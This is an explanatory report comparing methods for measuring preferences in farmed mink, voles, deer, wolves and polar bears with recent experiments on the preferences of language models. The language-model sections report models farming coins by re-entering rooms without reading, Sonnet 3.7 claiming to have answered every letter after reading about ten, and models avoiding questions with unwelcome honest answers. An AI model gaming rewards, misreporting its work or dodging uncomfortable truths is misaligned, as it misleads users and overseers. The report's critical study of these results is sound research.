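Suppose a mink visits a pool and an empty compartment 20 times a day each when their doors weigh 0.25 kilograms. When the doors weigh 1 kilogram, it visits the pool 10 times and the empty compartment twice. The two compartments look equally attractive at the lower weight, but visits to the pool fall less steeply as the doors get heavier, with a log-log slope of −0.5 compared with −1.7 for the empty compartment. The total door weight the mink moves each day to reach the pool doubles from 5 kilograms to 10, while the total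 for the empty compartment falls from 5 to 2.

In the real experiment, the pool ranked first on all four measures. *Using economic techniques*, a summary of four years of mink research, reports that the measures generally agreed, but that elasticity also depended on the effort needed to reach a resource when its door was unweighted. This could have affected the result for the platform, which the mink reached by climbing a two-metre vertical tunnel. If the climb takes as much effort as pushing 0.5 kilograms, raising the door weight from 0.25 to 1 kilogram only doubles the total effort, from the equivalent of 0.75 kilograms to 1.5. A mink that halved its visits would then have a true elasticity of −1, but an analyst who ignored the climb would calculate −0.5 and overestimate how much the mink valued the platform.

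Mason and colleagues also looked for evidence that did not depend on choices. They blocked access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by about 50% without food and 34% without the pool, but did not increase when they blocked the second nest or the empty compartment, which suggests that a blocked door was not stressful in itself. The researchers describe the responses to losing food and losing the pool as indistinguishable, but the test statistic in their manuscript (t = 2.47 with 14 animals) would normally indicate a significant difference. Unless it is a misprint, the mink may have minded losing the pool less than losing food.

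### Twenty minutes a day in the water

Mink seem to value the pool much less if we measure the time they spend there. *To swim or not to swim*, a 2008 review by Vinke, Hansen, Cooper and colleagues, cites a study in which 28 young mink were in or around a freely available bath in only 1.4% of observations, or about 20 minutes a day. An earlier study of 40 adults found the same percentage. If the bath made up a fifth of the enclosure, the ratio of use to availability would be 0.07, and a habitat analyst would conclude that mink strongly avoid water, even though most work hard for access to it.

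The two measures differ because a mink can get what it wants from the water quickly. In one study, single swims lasted between 2 and 55 seconds. Time spent depends on how long an activity takes, whereas how hard an animal will work for access depends on how much it wants to be able to do the activity at all. In other experiments reviewed by Vinke and colleagues, mink pressed a lever for either swimming water or a running wheel. Demand was equally inelastic for both, but the mink needed more running than swimming before they were satisfied, so ranking the two by time spent would have put the wheel well above the water.

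Visit counts can also mislead. In another experiment, mink visited the pool less often when it was made harder to enter, but they swam more on each visit. Their use of the pool therefore fell less than their visit count did, for the same reason that visit counts and durations gave different results in the two-room example.

Mink also differ in how much they will do to reach the bath. Fourteen of the 40 adults never entered it. In an experiment where mink had to go through water to get between their food and their nest, they made the trip less often and scratched at a blocked dry tunnel, so for some of them water was an obstacle. The cortisol result has not been replicated consistently. When the bath was blocked in a later experiment, the mink scrabbled to get in but showed no significant hormone response.

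Vinke and colleagues conclude that swimming is probably not an innate need. They describe water as an incentive that creates the motivation to use it. Mink that have used a bath may be stressed when they lose it, but mink that have never had one do not consistently show signs of missing it. If so, how hard experienced mink work to reach a pool does not establish that other farmed mink suffer without one. It is still good evidence that mink would use and value a pool if farmers provided it.

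### Food that voles leave behind

Researchers can seldom install doors for free-ranging animals, but they can measure when an animal gives up on a source of food. In *Is density-dependent resource harvest a reliable habitat indicator for conservation and management?*, Morris and Mukherjee (2007) filled plastic bottles with sand and mixed four grams of millet into each. A vole finds the first seeds easily, but its search slows as fewer remain. Ecologists call the amount of food left when the animal gives up the giving-up density.

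The theory says that the animal should leave when its rate of finding food falls to

H = C + μF/(∂F/∂e) + (∂F/∂t)/(p ∂F/∂e).

C is the energy the vole burns while searching. In the second term, μ is the rate at which predators would kill it there and F is its fitness, roughly its prospects of surviving and reproducing. In the third, ∂F/∂t is what it could gain by spending the time elsewhere, and p is its chance of survival. Dividing by ∂F/∂e, the value of a little more energy, converts danger and lost time into food. Suppose that each hour of searching burns the equivalent of 0.2 grams of seed, the danger is equivalent to losing 0.3 grams, and the lost time to losing 0.1 grams. The vole should then leave when it finds less than 0.6 grams an hour.

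Morris and Mukherjee put the bottles in pairs, one under a shrub or small tree and the other in the open a metre or two away. Both bottles held the same seed and sand, and a vole could leave either one just as easily to feed elsewhere. Any difference in how much seed was left should therefore mostly reflect how dangerous the voles perceived each spot to be. After 48 hours, the voles had left an average of 3.20 grams in the open and 2.85 grams under cover, which means they took about 44% more seed from the bottles under cover. In dense alder forest, where even the "open" bottles were under the canopy, there was no reliable difference.

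Timing the voles might have been less useful than measuring the food they left, because a nervous vole may take longer over each seed while it watches for predators. But leftovers depend on hunger as well as danger. A hungry animal values energy more, which shrinks the danger term, so it leaves less food even if the place is no safer. In 2005 the voles left less food in enclosures that held more voles, as one would expect if each had less to eat. In 2006 the number of voles in an enclosure made no difference, and they left more food overall than in 2005 despite living at higher densities.

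Morris and Mukherjee think that the third term explains the change. A storm at the end of July 2006 broke a drought and produced a flush of plant growth, so voles had more valuable things to do than dig for the last seeds. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and they recommend that future experiments do so by adding food nearby. They also excluded pairs of bottles that the voles had not used, because they could not be sure the animals had found them. The difference between open and covered bottles remained when these pairs were included.

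### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025, updated May 2026) adapted these designs to three of Anthropic's Claude models. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity.

The researchers then put each model in a text-based environment with four rooms off a hallway. Each room held 20 letters, written as messages from users. One room's letters matched the model's stated interests. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism of the model. The program shuffled the rooms for every session and began with a tour that showed the model the first 25 words of every letter. The model therefore knew more about its options than a battery hen choosing an outside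 run for the first time. It could then move between rooms, wait, or read letters, which it answered automatically.

The three models each had ten sessions in each of three conditions, for a total of 90. In the free condition, moving between rooms cost nothing. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins after reading four letters, and from then on had to pay 20 coins to enter the room that matched its interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, it instead earned 2 coins for entering the room that matched its interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism.

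The table gives the average number of letters read per session, calculated from the session records. A few of these averages differ slightly from those printed in the paper.

| Model and condition | Stated interests | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, cost | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Opus 4, reward | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
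| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, cost | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, reward | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7, free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Sonnet 3.7, cost | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Sonnet 3.7, reward | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

In the free condition, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 read almost equally from every room. Opus 4 still read most about its interests when entering that room cost ten times as much as entering the criticism room. Sonnet 4 switched to the criticism room when it paid best, reading more letters there than about its interests in nine of the ten sessions and the same number in the tenth.

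The result for Opus 4 in the cost condition is weaker than it sounds. Its favourite room led the criticism room by 1.6 letters a session, with a standard error of about 0.85, and the totals include the four letters it read before the coins appeared. The model also paid per room entry, not per letter, so it could pay once and read everything inside. In the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with between 128 and 198 of its 200 coins, so it paid to enter its favourite room at most three times in each. In one of these sessions, it spent only 2 coins, the price of a single entry to the criticism room, and read four letters about its interests without paying for them.

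No one told the models what the coins were for. Tagliabue and Dung compare their prices with ordinary consumer demand, in which a 10% rise in price typically reduces purchases by about 10%, and argue that continued reading at such a high price implies a strong preference. But while a mink has to push harder to open a heavier door, spending a coin that has no use may not cost a language model anything. Opus 4 also sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

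Tagliabue and Dung describe Opus 4 as still preferring its interests in the reward condition, based on an average lead of 0.3 letters. However, criticism was ahead in five sessions, interests in four, and one was a tie. The coins had removed any clear preference for the interests room but had not created one for the criticism room.

### Waiting, loops and coins

Ranking places by how long the models spent in them would have given different results. Opus 4 spent a large share of its sessions waiting in the hallway or in a room and writing about its need to absorb what it had read. An analyst could have concluded from this that it liked the hallway. That may be partly right, because Opus 4 described introspection as more rewarding than the letters, and waiting was one of the available actions. But a comparison between the four rooms leaves out waiting, and a ranking by time credits it to wherever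 the model was.

Some of the waiting may reflect a mistake about how many letters were left, rather than a preference. Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped exploring after five or six minutes and waited. It wrote that it had answered all the letters, but it had read only about ten of the 80. Sonnet 4 often settled in one room and wrote a series of similar diary entries, or kept misreading the list of available actions. Tagliabue and Dung suggest that this repetitive behavior arose because the program gave the number of letters only at the start of a session and kept only the last 100 entries of the history, so the number eventually disappeared.

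Visit counts would have been misleading for a different reason. The models found that they could collect coins by leaving and re-entering a room without reading anything. In one session, Sonnet 3.7 earned 1,842 coins. Since no entry paid more than 20, it must have entered rooms at least 93 times, but it read only eight letters, four of them in the criticism room. In another session, Sonnet 4 made at least 59 paid entries and read 11 letters. Visits in these sessions measured how strongly the models preferred coins, or how stuck they were in a routine, but not how much they liked criticism.

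Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that tying coins to entry let the models separate the coins from the letters. They reply that experiments on animals also make a resource harder to reach, so that use of the resource can measure preference. They add that models interested only in coins should all have behaved alike, whereas Sonnet 3.7 collected coins without apparent conflict and Opus 4 sometimes criticised itself for doing so. The first reply works for the cost condition but not for the reward condition, where a model earned coins by entering even if it read nothing. The second is also inconclusive, because models may differ in how readily they notice or repeat an easy way to earn coins, even if they have no interest in the letters.

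Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fit preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, including short-sighted planning, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the previous action. With a term for repetition, an analyst need not count every wait in a long run as separate evidence that the language model likes waiting.

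### Choosing a task and having to do it

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues offered 20 models from ten companies a series of choices between two tasks instead of between rooms. Each model then had to do the task it chose, so its choice had a consequence, unlike a mere statement of which task it would prefer.

One experiment let models choose between a task of a given length and a version twice as long, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Three of the six kinds of task were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. If only output length mattered, a model should choose the shorter version equally often for tedious and creative tasks. Most models chose it more often for tedious tasks at the same output length, and this gap was generally larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues note that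 output length is only a stand-in for effort, but comparing tedious and creative tasks still separates dislike of tedium from dislike of length.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers created by letting models write whatever they liked and working backwards to questions that would produce similar text. Almost every model preferred these to every category of human question. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model had written the leisure questions, so some of their appeal may have come from their style.

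The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, which means that, with everything else equal, a model would choose such a question over one that carried no uncomfortable truth only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the disagreement instead of flattering the user. If an assistant can choose its questions, its usage log may contain few unwelcome answers even if users often ask questions that call for them.

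A third experiment used professional tasks. Technical and scientific work was generally popular and real estate was not, although the models agreed with one another less than they had about questions. To save money, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The models had no information about this limit when they chose, so they were still choosing whole tasks.

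The order in which options are presented can affect a language model's choice. In the question experiment, six of the 20 models had a strong bias towards either the first or the second position, which they would choose at least 76% of the time if the options were equally attractive. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, much as an animal researcher swaps the doors, and estimated the bias separately. But it still affected their measure of coherence, which counts how often a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models were more coherent in their choices of questions, even when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. For professional tasks, there was no reliable trend after this exclusion.

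Most of these experiments force the model to pick one of the two options. In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues examined what happens when the model can decline. They asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose what to do in dilemmas where such values conflict. They used each set of answers to rank 16 values and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

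When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract value comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two sets of choices varied widely between models. It generally rose when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the abstract values, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. The researchers had dropped these neutral answers, leaving only the comparisons in which the models stated a preference. But when the models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

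This last result may reflect noise rather than models acting against their stated values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model answers "depends" to 95% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain, or about one per pair if each dilemma sets just one value against another. A ranking based on so few decisions is mostly noise. Forced choice, by contrast, produces a full ranking even from an indifferent model. Dawkins's hens could split their time between the cage and the pen, and that was informative. An experiment that lets a model express indifference should likewise count those answers as results.

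The dilemmas were also hypothetical. Wang and colleagues object to calling answers to hypothetical questions revealed preferences, because the choices have no consequences, and they would presumably object here too.

### Training and instructions

In all the language-model experiments, the models may only be doing what their training or instructions led them to do. In the four-room experiment, for example, training could have taught Opus 4 both to say that it likes discussing consciousness and to pick letters about it. The agreement between its words and choices would then show that the training had a consistent effect, but would not be independent evidence of a preference behind both.

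Tagliabue and Dung accept that training may predispose models to behave in certain ways, but they answer the narrower objection that the models were trying to please the user. The letters appeared to come from many users with different interests, and nothing indicated which room the experimenters wanted the model to choose. The experimenters also told each model only that it was an AI agent reading letters. In pilot tests, Opus 4 often suspected that it was being tested, but it did not say so in the recorded sessions. These points make it less likely that the models were trying to please the user, but they do not address what the models learned in training.

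Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences they found. Companies want models that will do tedious work, and nobody has an obvious reason to train them to dislike real estate. The researchers admit that they could not test where the preferences came from, because they had no access to the models from before the later stage of training.

Training can also change choices that nobody was trying to influence. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of one model on documents about how people use AI assistants. The documents covered the same tasks, but in one version most users wanted to help others and in another most wanted to exploit them. The models then played a game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges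 in which a human partner had returned little, the model that had read about helpful users sent about $4.30. The model that had read about exploitative users sent $0.08, but it sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record. A preference can therefore come from training even when it serves no training objective, and an aversion to real estate might have arisen in a similar way.

It is not clear that the origin of a model's preference disqualifies it. A hen's preference for an outside run also depends on its upbringing, and this report uses "preference" to mean what an agent would choose, regardless of how it came to choose that way. The origin matters more for judging whether satisfying the preference would benefit the model, or whether the next version will share it.

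Instructions are a more immediate problem because a change of wording can alter the choice. When Tagliabue and Dung told Sonnet 3.7 how many of the 20 letters in a room it had read, it began to finish every letter before moving on. They also gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire. Asking Opus 4 to put its answers in a block of code raised its average score from 178 to 204, on a scale from 42 to 294, although the questions had not changed.

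Instructions only partly determine what a model chooses. Before presenting dilemmas, Mahajan and colleagues gave each model a ranked list of the values it had stated. This seldom brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas, some more concerned with their own earnings and others with fairness or the environment, and had them play three games about shared resources. The choices broadly reflected the personas, though results differed between models and games.

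Abels and colleagues also tested whether preferences measured in one setting predicted choices in another. Preferences from 15 standard economic tests, each designed to isolate a concern such as inequality, did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, where several concerns conflicted. Preferences estimated from one game did help predict choices in the others. Observing a model when its goals conflict may therefore be a better way to predict its behavior in such situations than testing each goal separately.

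## Tracking animals where availability and movement costs vary

Ecologists cannot give free-ranging animals identical options, but they can compare animals whose surroundings differ. For example, meadow may cover half of one deer's home range and almost none of another's, or one bear may have to swim to a place that another can walk to. How a selection estimate changes with these conditions can be more informative than the estimate itself.

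### A deer that needs six hours of meadow

An animal that keeps to a fixed routine can seem to select meadow where meadow is scarce and avoid it where it is common, as in the example of the 50 locations in meadow and forest. A fixed need has the same effect. Suppose a deer has to feed in meadow for six hours a day, however much meadow there is, and spends the other eighteen hours in forest. Its use of meadow is always 25%, so its coefficient for meadow relative to forest is 1.10 where meadow covers 10% of its range and −1.10 where it covers half. Once an animal has enough of a habitat it needs, adding more raises availability but not use, so the animal can seem to avoid that habitat.

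A forecast based on such a coefficient could be badly wrong. Suppose an ecologist studies the deer where meadow covers half the ground, and a forester then plants trees until only 10% is meadow. With a constant coefficient of −1.10, the model predicts that the deer will spend 51 minutes a day in meadow, even though it still needs six hours there.

The amount of one habitat can also affect the use of another. If the deer feeds equally well on clover, a new clover field may halve its time in meadow, even though the meadow is as large and as good as before. A model of meadow use therefore has to account for the clover.

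Even when habitats are equally available, as the strict definition of preference requires, the time an animal spends in each does not show whether it could do without one of them. Where meadow and forest each cover half the range, this deer spends three quarters of its time in forest, but it may still need meadow, just as the mink that swam for only a few minutes may still need to swim.

### Saturation in roe deer and reindeer

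The term "functional response" comes from the study of predators. In 1959 C. S. Holling described how the number of prey an animal eats depends on prey density. In a type I response, consumption rises in proportion to density. In type II it rises quickly and then levels off, because even a shrew surrounded by insects needs time to handle each one. In type III it rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off. Atle Mysterud and Rolf Ims applied the idea to habitat in 1998 and showed that an animal's use of a land cover type within its home range does not simply rise in proportion to how much of that type is available.

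In *Holling meets habitat selection*, Dupke, Peters and colleagues (2021) fitted Holling's curves to 15,267 locations of 36 roe deer in the Bavarian Forest National Park in Germany. They divided the park into 11 land cover types and measured how much of each type was in each deer's home range each month. The deer's use of almost every land cover type rose non-linearly with its availability, most often following a type II curve. The curves also differed between summer and winter, between noon and midnight, and sometimes between the sexes.

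In a type II response, use of a habitat that covers a share A of the range is

use = aA/(1 + ahA),

where a is the initial slope and 1/h is the ceiling. With a = 3 and h = 4, use rises from 9% to 21% as availability goes from 5% to 50%. The ratio of use to availability falls from 1.9 to 0.4, so an analyst would report selection in the first home range and avoidance in the second, even though the second deer spends more than twice as long in the habitat.

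Dupke and colleagues hope that the fitted curves will give each land cover type an attraction value that does not depend on availability. The initial slope is a reasonable candidate because it describes use before the animal has had enough. But it still depends on what else is in the home range, as the clover example shows. A deer also partly chooses its home range, so the deer with a lot of meadow may be the ones that like meadow most. Comparing them with other deer may therefore not show how one deer would respond to having more meadow.

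Sometimes the habitat that animals use changes in absolute terms, not just relative to availability. *Functional response in habitat selection and the tradeoffs between foraging niche components* compared reindeer at two sites. Reindeer at the richer site, Sarsøyra, used patches with less plant biomass than reindeer at the poorer site, Brøggerhalvøya, used on average. The study's explanation is that reindeer with plenty to eat can look for high-quality plants, which do not grow in the densest patches. Someone who had tracked only the Sarsøyra animals might have concluded that the quantity of food is unimportant to reindeer.

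### Coefficients that depend on availability

Matthiopoulos, Hebblewhite and colleagues (2011), in *Generalised functional responses for species distributions*, proposed a way to include such changes in a resource selection function. The analyst pools animals from landscapes with different amounts of each habitat and lets the coefficient depend on those amounts. In the simplest version, the coefficient in landscape i is

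bᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the average availability of the habitat there. The log weight of a place with feature x is then γ₀x + γ₁Aᵢx. The second term is an ordinary interaction, so standard regression software can estimate it. Further terms can make the coefficient for meadow depend on the amount of clover.

Hierarchical models give each animal its own coefficients. This allows for differences between animals but doesn't explain them, and the models' best prediction for an animal in a new landscape is the population average. Matthiopoulos and colleagues report that their method predicted considerably better than existing hierarchical models, both in simulations and with wolf tracks.

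Suppose the analyst has data on the deer that spends six hours a day in meadow from two landscapes, one with 10% meadow and one with 50%, and assumes that the coefficient changes linearly with availability. For a third landscape with 25% meadow, the model predicts 7.3 hours of use a day, which is close to the actual six. For one with 2% meadow, it predicts only 2.1 hours. If the coefficient instead changed linearly with the log odds of availability, with a slope of −1, the prediction would be six hours everywhere. With only two landscapes, the analyst could not tell from the data which form was right, and the choice matters most where a habitat is about to become rare.

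Rare habitats also give the least reliable estimates. If meadow makes up 1% of a home range, an animal wandering at random would have about one of its 100 locations there, but it could easily have none or three, giving a ratio of use to availability of 0 or 3. *Data from: Functional responses in habitat selection* warns that some methods are sensitive to coefficients estimated for animals that have little of a habitat. When an analyst plots each animal's coefficient against availability, a few such animals can change the slope of the fitted line.

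### Wolves, roads and logged forest

Muhly, Johnson and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Functional response of wolves to human development across boreal North America* to study how wolves respond to roads and to cutblocks, the patches where loggers have removed trees. The study covered 172 wolves in seven regions that together span more than a million square kilometres of Canada. Roads make travel easier but bring wolves closer to people. Young growth in cutblocks attracts moose and deer.

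For each wolf location, the researchers drew ten random points at distances up to about the width of a home range, so that the comparison covered ground a wolf could reach within a year. They generally kept only one wolf per pack, because pack members do not choose independently. The paper's figure of 604,650 wolf locations probably counts the random points, since one location a day for about a year from each of 172 wolves would give at most about 63,000.

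The response to roads was the opposite of the deer's response to meadow. In summer, the coefficient for road density rose by 5.33 for each extra kilometre of road per square kilometre in the region. Average road density ranged from 0.001 to 0.122 kilometres per square kilometre across regions. With no cutblocks in the region, a patch with one kilometre of road would get 15% as much use as a roadless patch in the region with the lowest road density, and 29% as much in the region with the highest. Selection for cutblocks was also stronger where cutblocks were more common.

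Muhly and colleagues write that wolves switched from avoiding roads to selecting them once a region had more than about 0.075 kilometres of road per square kilometre, but their coefficients do not appear to support this. In the units given, the summer coefficient would not become positive until road density reached about 0.35, nearly three times the highest regional average, even with no cutblocks. Unless they rescaled the densities before fitting the model, the wolves' avoidance of roads weakened but did not reverse.

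In summer, wolves also avoided roads more strongly in regions with many cutblocks, and avoided cutblocks more strongly in regions with many roads. In the boreal foothills, which had the most of both, the model's road coefficient is −2.24, lower than in a region with neither. In winter, these interactions were too small to distinguish from chance. Muhly and colleagues suggest that wolves use roads to find prey where it is scarce and switch to cutblocks where it is plentiful, and that they may not tolerate many of both. The researchers also suggest that avoiding roads no longer makes a wolf safer when roads are everywhere. The tracks alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

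To test the model in new places, the researchers left out each region in turn, fitted the model to the other six, and compared its predictions with where the wolves in the missing region went. They did this separately for summer and winter. The predictions explained 80% to 100% of the variation in the number of locations across habitat scores, and the slopes of predicted against observed use ranged from 0.87 to 1.22, where 1 is ideal.

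These are good scores, but they don't show how much the varying coefficients helped. One of the best results came from the western taiga shield, which had no recorded cutblocks and almost no roads, so the model's predictions there must have depended almost entirely on vegetation. The paper gives no scores for a model with constant coefficients, which might have done nearly as well.

In some regions, the model predicted too much use of the best habitat and too little of the worst. These included the central boreal plains, where wolves eat many beavers, which are less closely associated with cutblocks than moose are. Pooling data across landscapes assumes that the animals have the same preferences in all of them, just as inferring a reward from several environments does. Seven regions are also a small sample for separating the effects of roads and cutblocks from those of everything else that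 differs between regions.

Even the regional averages depended on which wolves had collars. In the boreal foothills, the average road density was 0.122 around the 26 wolves tracked in summer and 0.011 around the two tracked in winter, though the roads themselves presumably had not changed. *Within Reach?* makes the related point that an animal that cannot travel far may encounter a different mix of habitats from the one in the wider landscape. A regional average can therefore be a poor measure of what was available to any one animal.

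### What a step costs a polar bear

A step selection function allows for distance by comparing each move with others of similar length, but a kilometre of swimming takes much more energy than a kilometre of walking. Klappstein, Potts and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-based step selection analysis*, put this energy into the model directly. In their *energy selection function*, the probability density of a step from A to B is

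p(B | A) = w(A, B)/∫ w(A, z) dz, where w(A, B) = exp(β₁G(A, B) − β₂C(A, B)).

G is the energy the animal can expect to gain from the step and C is the energy it uses. If both are in megajoules, an animal that cares only about its net gain has β₁ equal to β₂. Suppose the animal can expect to gain 6 megajoules from one step and use 4, or gain 2 from another and use 1. With both coefficients at 0.5, it favours the first step by odds of 1.65 to 1. If β₂ is 1 instead, the odds fall to 0.37 to 1, so the animal usually takes the second step, giving up 1 megajoule of net gain to save effort.

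The model has no separate movement kernel, because costs limit how far the animal goes. For example, if cost grows with the square of distance and gains have no effect, exp(−β₂C) is a bell curve centred on the animal's current position, and a larger β₂ makes the curve narrower.

Klappstein and colleagues applied the model to 7,526 four-hour steps by 23 adult female polar bears in the Beaufort Sea. Drifting ice moves bears even when they are asleep, so the researchers subtracted the drift to find how far each bear had moved itself. They used treadmill studies of captive bears to convert speed into energy. They then used ice cover to estimate how much of each step the bear swam, and assumed that swimming takes five times as much energy as walking. A step that would take 4 megajoules on foot would take 8 if the bear swam a quarter of it.

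The researchers estimated gains using a map of where bears were likely to kill seals, weighted by the seals' biomass. This map was itself a resource selection function, fitted to the locations of past kills. Its units were arbitrary, so the researchers could not compare β₁ with β₂ to find how much effort the bears would expend for a given amount of food. They also had to estimate the effort each step required, whereas a researcher who weights a door sets the effort needed to open it.

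All 23 bears selected against steps that used more energy. An extra megajoule made a step 24% to 62% less likely, depending on the bear. The evidence that bears selected for energy gains was much weaker. Two did, one selected against them, and the other 20 estimates were indistinguishable from zero. With 23 bears, one estimate distinguishable from zero would be likely by chance alone.

The results don't establish Klappstein and colleagues' conclusion that these bears' movements were driven by saving energy. The random points for each step came from a disc slightly wider than the longest recorded step, and half the points in such a disc are more than 78% of that step's length away. Median energy use was 19.7 megajoules for the random steps and 8.1 for the real ones. Any bear that usually travels well below its maximum distance will appear to select against energy use, whether it is saving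 energy, eating a seal or unable to go faster for four hours. In machine learning terms, the model puts the limits on movement into the reward instead of the transitions. The researchers mention mechanical constraints as a possible reason for their result, and they point out that the random points are only a device for computing the integral. But β₂ still includes the effects of everything that keeps steps short.

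The bears may still have cared about seals despite the weak result for gains. The seal map's cells were 6.25 kilometres wide, so many alternative steps scored nearly the same as the step the bear took. The bears also may not have known where the seals were. Some tracks were recorded before heavy feeding begins in mid-April, and courting males can keep a female in poor hunting areas for up to 18 days.

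One clear advantage of the model over an ordinary step selection function is that it separates gains from costs. When the researchers fitted a step selection function to the same bears, it indicated that seven of them preferred a particular level of ice cover, between 61% and 100%. The function could not show whether those bears were avoiding open water because swimming is hard work or looking for ice with seals. The model at least treats these explanations separately, and better measurements of gains and costs might distinguish them.

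### Resting, feeding and travelling

A bear wants different things from a place when it is sleeping on the ice, waiting at a seal's breathing hole or crossing to another floe. Klappstein and colleagues suggest extending their model so that the coefficients change with the animal's behaviour. Their suggestion also applies to ordinary selection estimates, because an average over several behaviours may describe none of them.

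Suppose meadow and forest each cover half of a deer's range. The deer spends 80% of its feeding time in meadow and 80% of its resting time in forest. If it feeds for half the day and rests for the other half, it uses the two habitats equally, and its coefficient for meadow is zero. The deer appears indifferent, although it has a strong preference both when feeding and when resting. If it rests for 70% of the day in winter, its meadow use drops to 38% and the coefficient to −0.49. An analyst would report a new aversion to meadow, although only the deer's resting time had changed.

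An animal may also walk along a road to get somewhere else and rarely stop beside it. A high estimate of its preference for roads would then help someone planning a wildlife crossing but mislead someone choosing land for a reserve.

Most tracks do not record what the animal was doing, so ecologists often infer its behaviour with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that the animal is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical step lengths and turning angles. Short steps with sharp turns suggest searching or feeding, and long straight ones suggest travel. The model estimates these patterns together with the probabilities of switching between states, which can depend on habitat features. Because the model does not compare use with availability, it shows what an animal tends to do in a place, not whether the animal chose to be there. Some newer models combine hidden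 states with step selection and estimate separate habitat coefficients for each state.

### One seal and three kinds of model

*An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* shows how much these choices matter, using the ringed seal for which three models gave different results about prey diversity. The seal carried a satellite tag in Hudson Bay from late October 2012 to mid-March 2013. The researchers smoothed the irregular, error-prone signals into 140 locations, one for each day.

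| Model | What it compares | Relationship with prey diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Resource selection function, all 140 locations | Used places with the whole area inside an outline of the track | Positive and statistically significant |
| Resource selection function, every tenth location | The same | About as strong, but not significant |
| Step selection functions | Each day's move with other possible moves | Much weaker and not significant |
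| Hidden Markov model | Slow, moderate and fast movement | Positive for slow movement, negative for moderate, little change for fast |

The maps from the resource selection function and the slow state of the hidden Markov model both highlighted a small area with diverse prey, while those from the step selection functions spread the seal's predicted use much more evenly. A conservation agency could have drawn very different boundaries for a protected area from the same track, depending on which model it used.

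The three results are consistent with each other. A seal could spend the winter in a part of the bay with diverse prey, move slowly while there, and still not head for the most diverse water within a day's swim. The resource selection function and the hidden Markov model may also agree partly because a seal that slows down in an area stays there longer, which leaves more recorded locations. Slow movement often indicates feeding, but a seal resting on the ice is also slow, and one location per day is not enough to distinguish feeding from resting.

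The full track gave a significant result, but the significance disappeared when the researchers kept only every tenth location. They attribute the original result to the similarity of successive locations. They are right to distrust the first standard error, but this test does not prove their explanation. Only 14 locations remained, and removing that much data can make a real effect lose its significance even if the locations are independent. The estimate itself hardly changed, as with the simulated seabirds. Data on one seal and one habitat feature are not enough to determine whether prey diversity matters to the seal.

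### Missing positions

All of these methods assume that a recorded track is a fair sample of where the animal was. A GPS collar needs a clear view of the sky, which dense trees or steep slopes can block. If the collar fails more often in some habitats, the animal will appear to use those habitats less than it does.

Suppose a deer divides its time equally between meadow and forest, and its collar records a location in 95% of attempts in meadow and 70% in forest. Out of 100 attempts, the collar records 47.5 meadow locations and 35 forest locations on average, so forest makes up 42% of the track instead of 50%. More generally, if q(x) is the chance of a successful fix in a place with features x, recorded use is proportional to q(x)w(x)a(x), and the model estimates log w(x) + log q(x) instead of log w(x). In this example, the coefficient for forest is too low by 0.31 whatever the availability,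 and a longer track will not correct the error.

The bias also moves the point at which an animal seems to switch from selecting a habitat to avoiding it. For the deer that feeds in meadow for six hours a day, that point should come when meadow covers 25% of the range, but with this collar it comes at 31%.

If the analyst knows the success rate q in each habitat, weighting each location by 1/q removes the bias on average. Each forest location then counts as 1.43 locations and each meadow location as 1.05. Analysts can estimate the rates by leaving collars on posts in each habitat and counting how often they fail to record a location, but this test misses failures caused by the animal's behaviour. If an animal's body blocks the antenna while it rests, the missing locations will be mostly resting ones, and correcting for habitat will not restore the right mix of behaviours.

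Step selection functions lose more data because each step needs a successful fix at both ends. With the same success rates, the collar would record 90% of the steps that stay in meadow but only 49% of those that stay in forest. If the deer moves differently in forest, the estimated movement kernel will mostly describe how it moves in meadow.

Gaps in the habitat map can have a similar effect. Klappstein and colleagues discarded 34% of their polar bear locations because these fell outside the dates or area their seal map covered. The map reached only about 100 kilometres from the coast, so their estimates leave out what the bears did further offshore.

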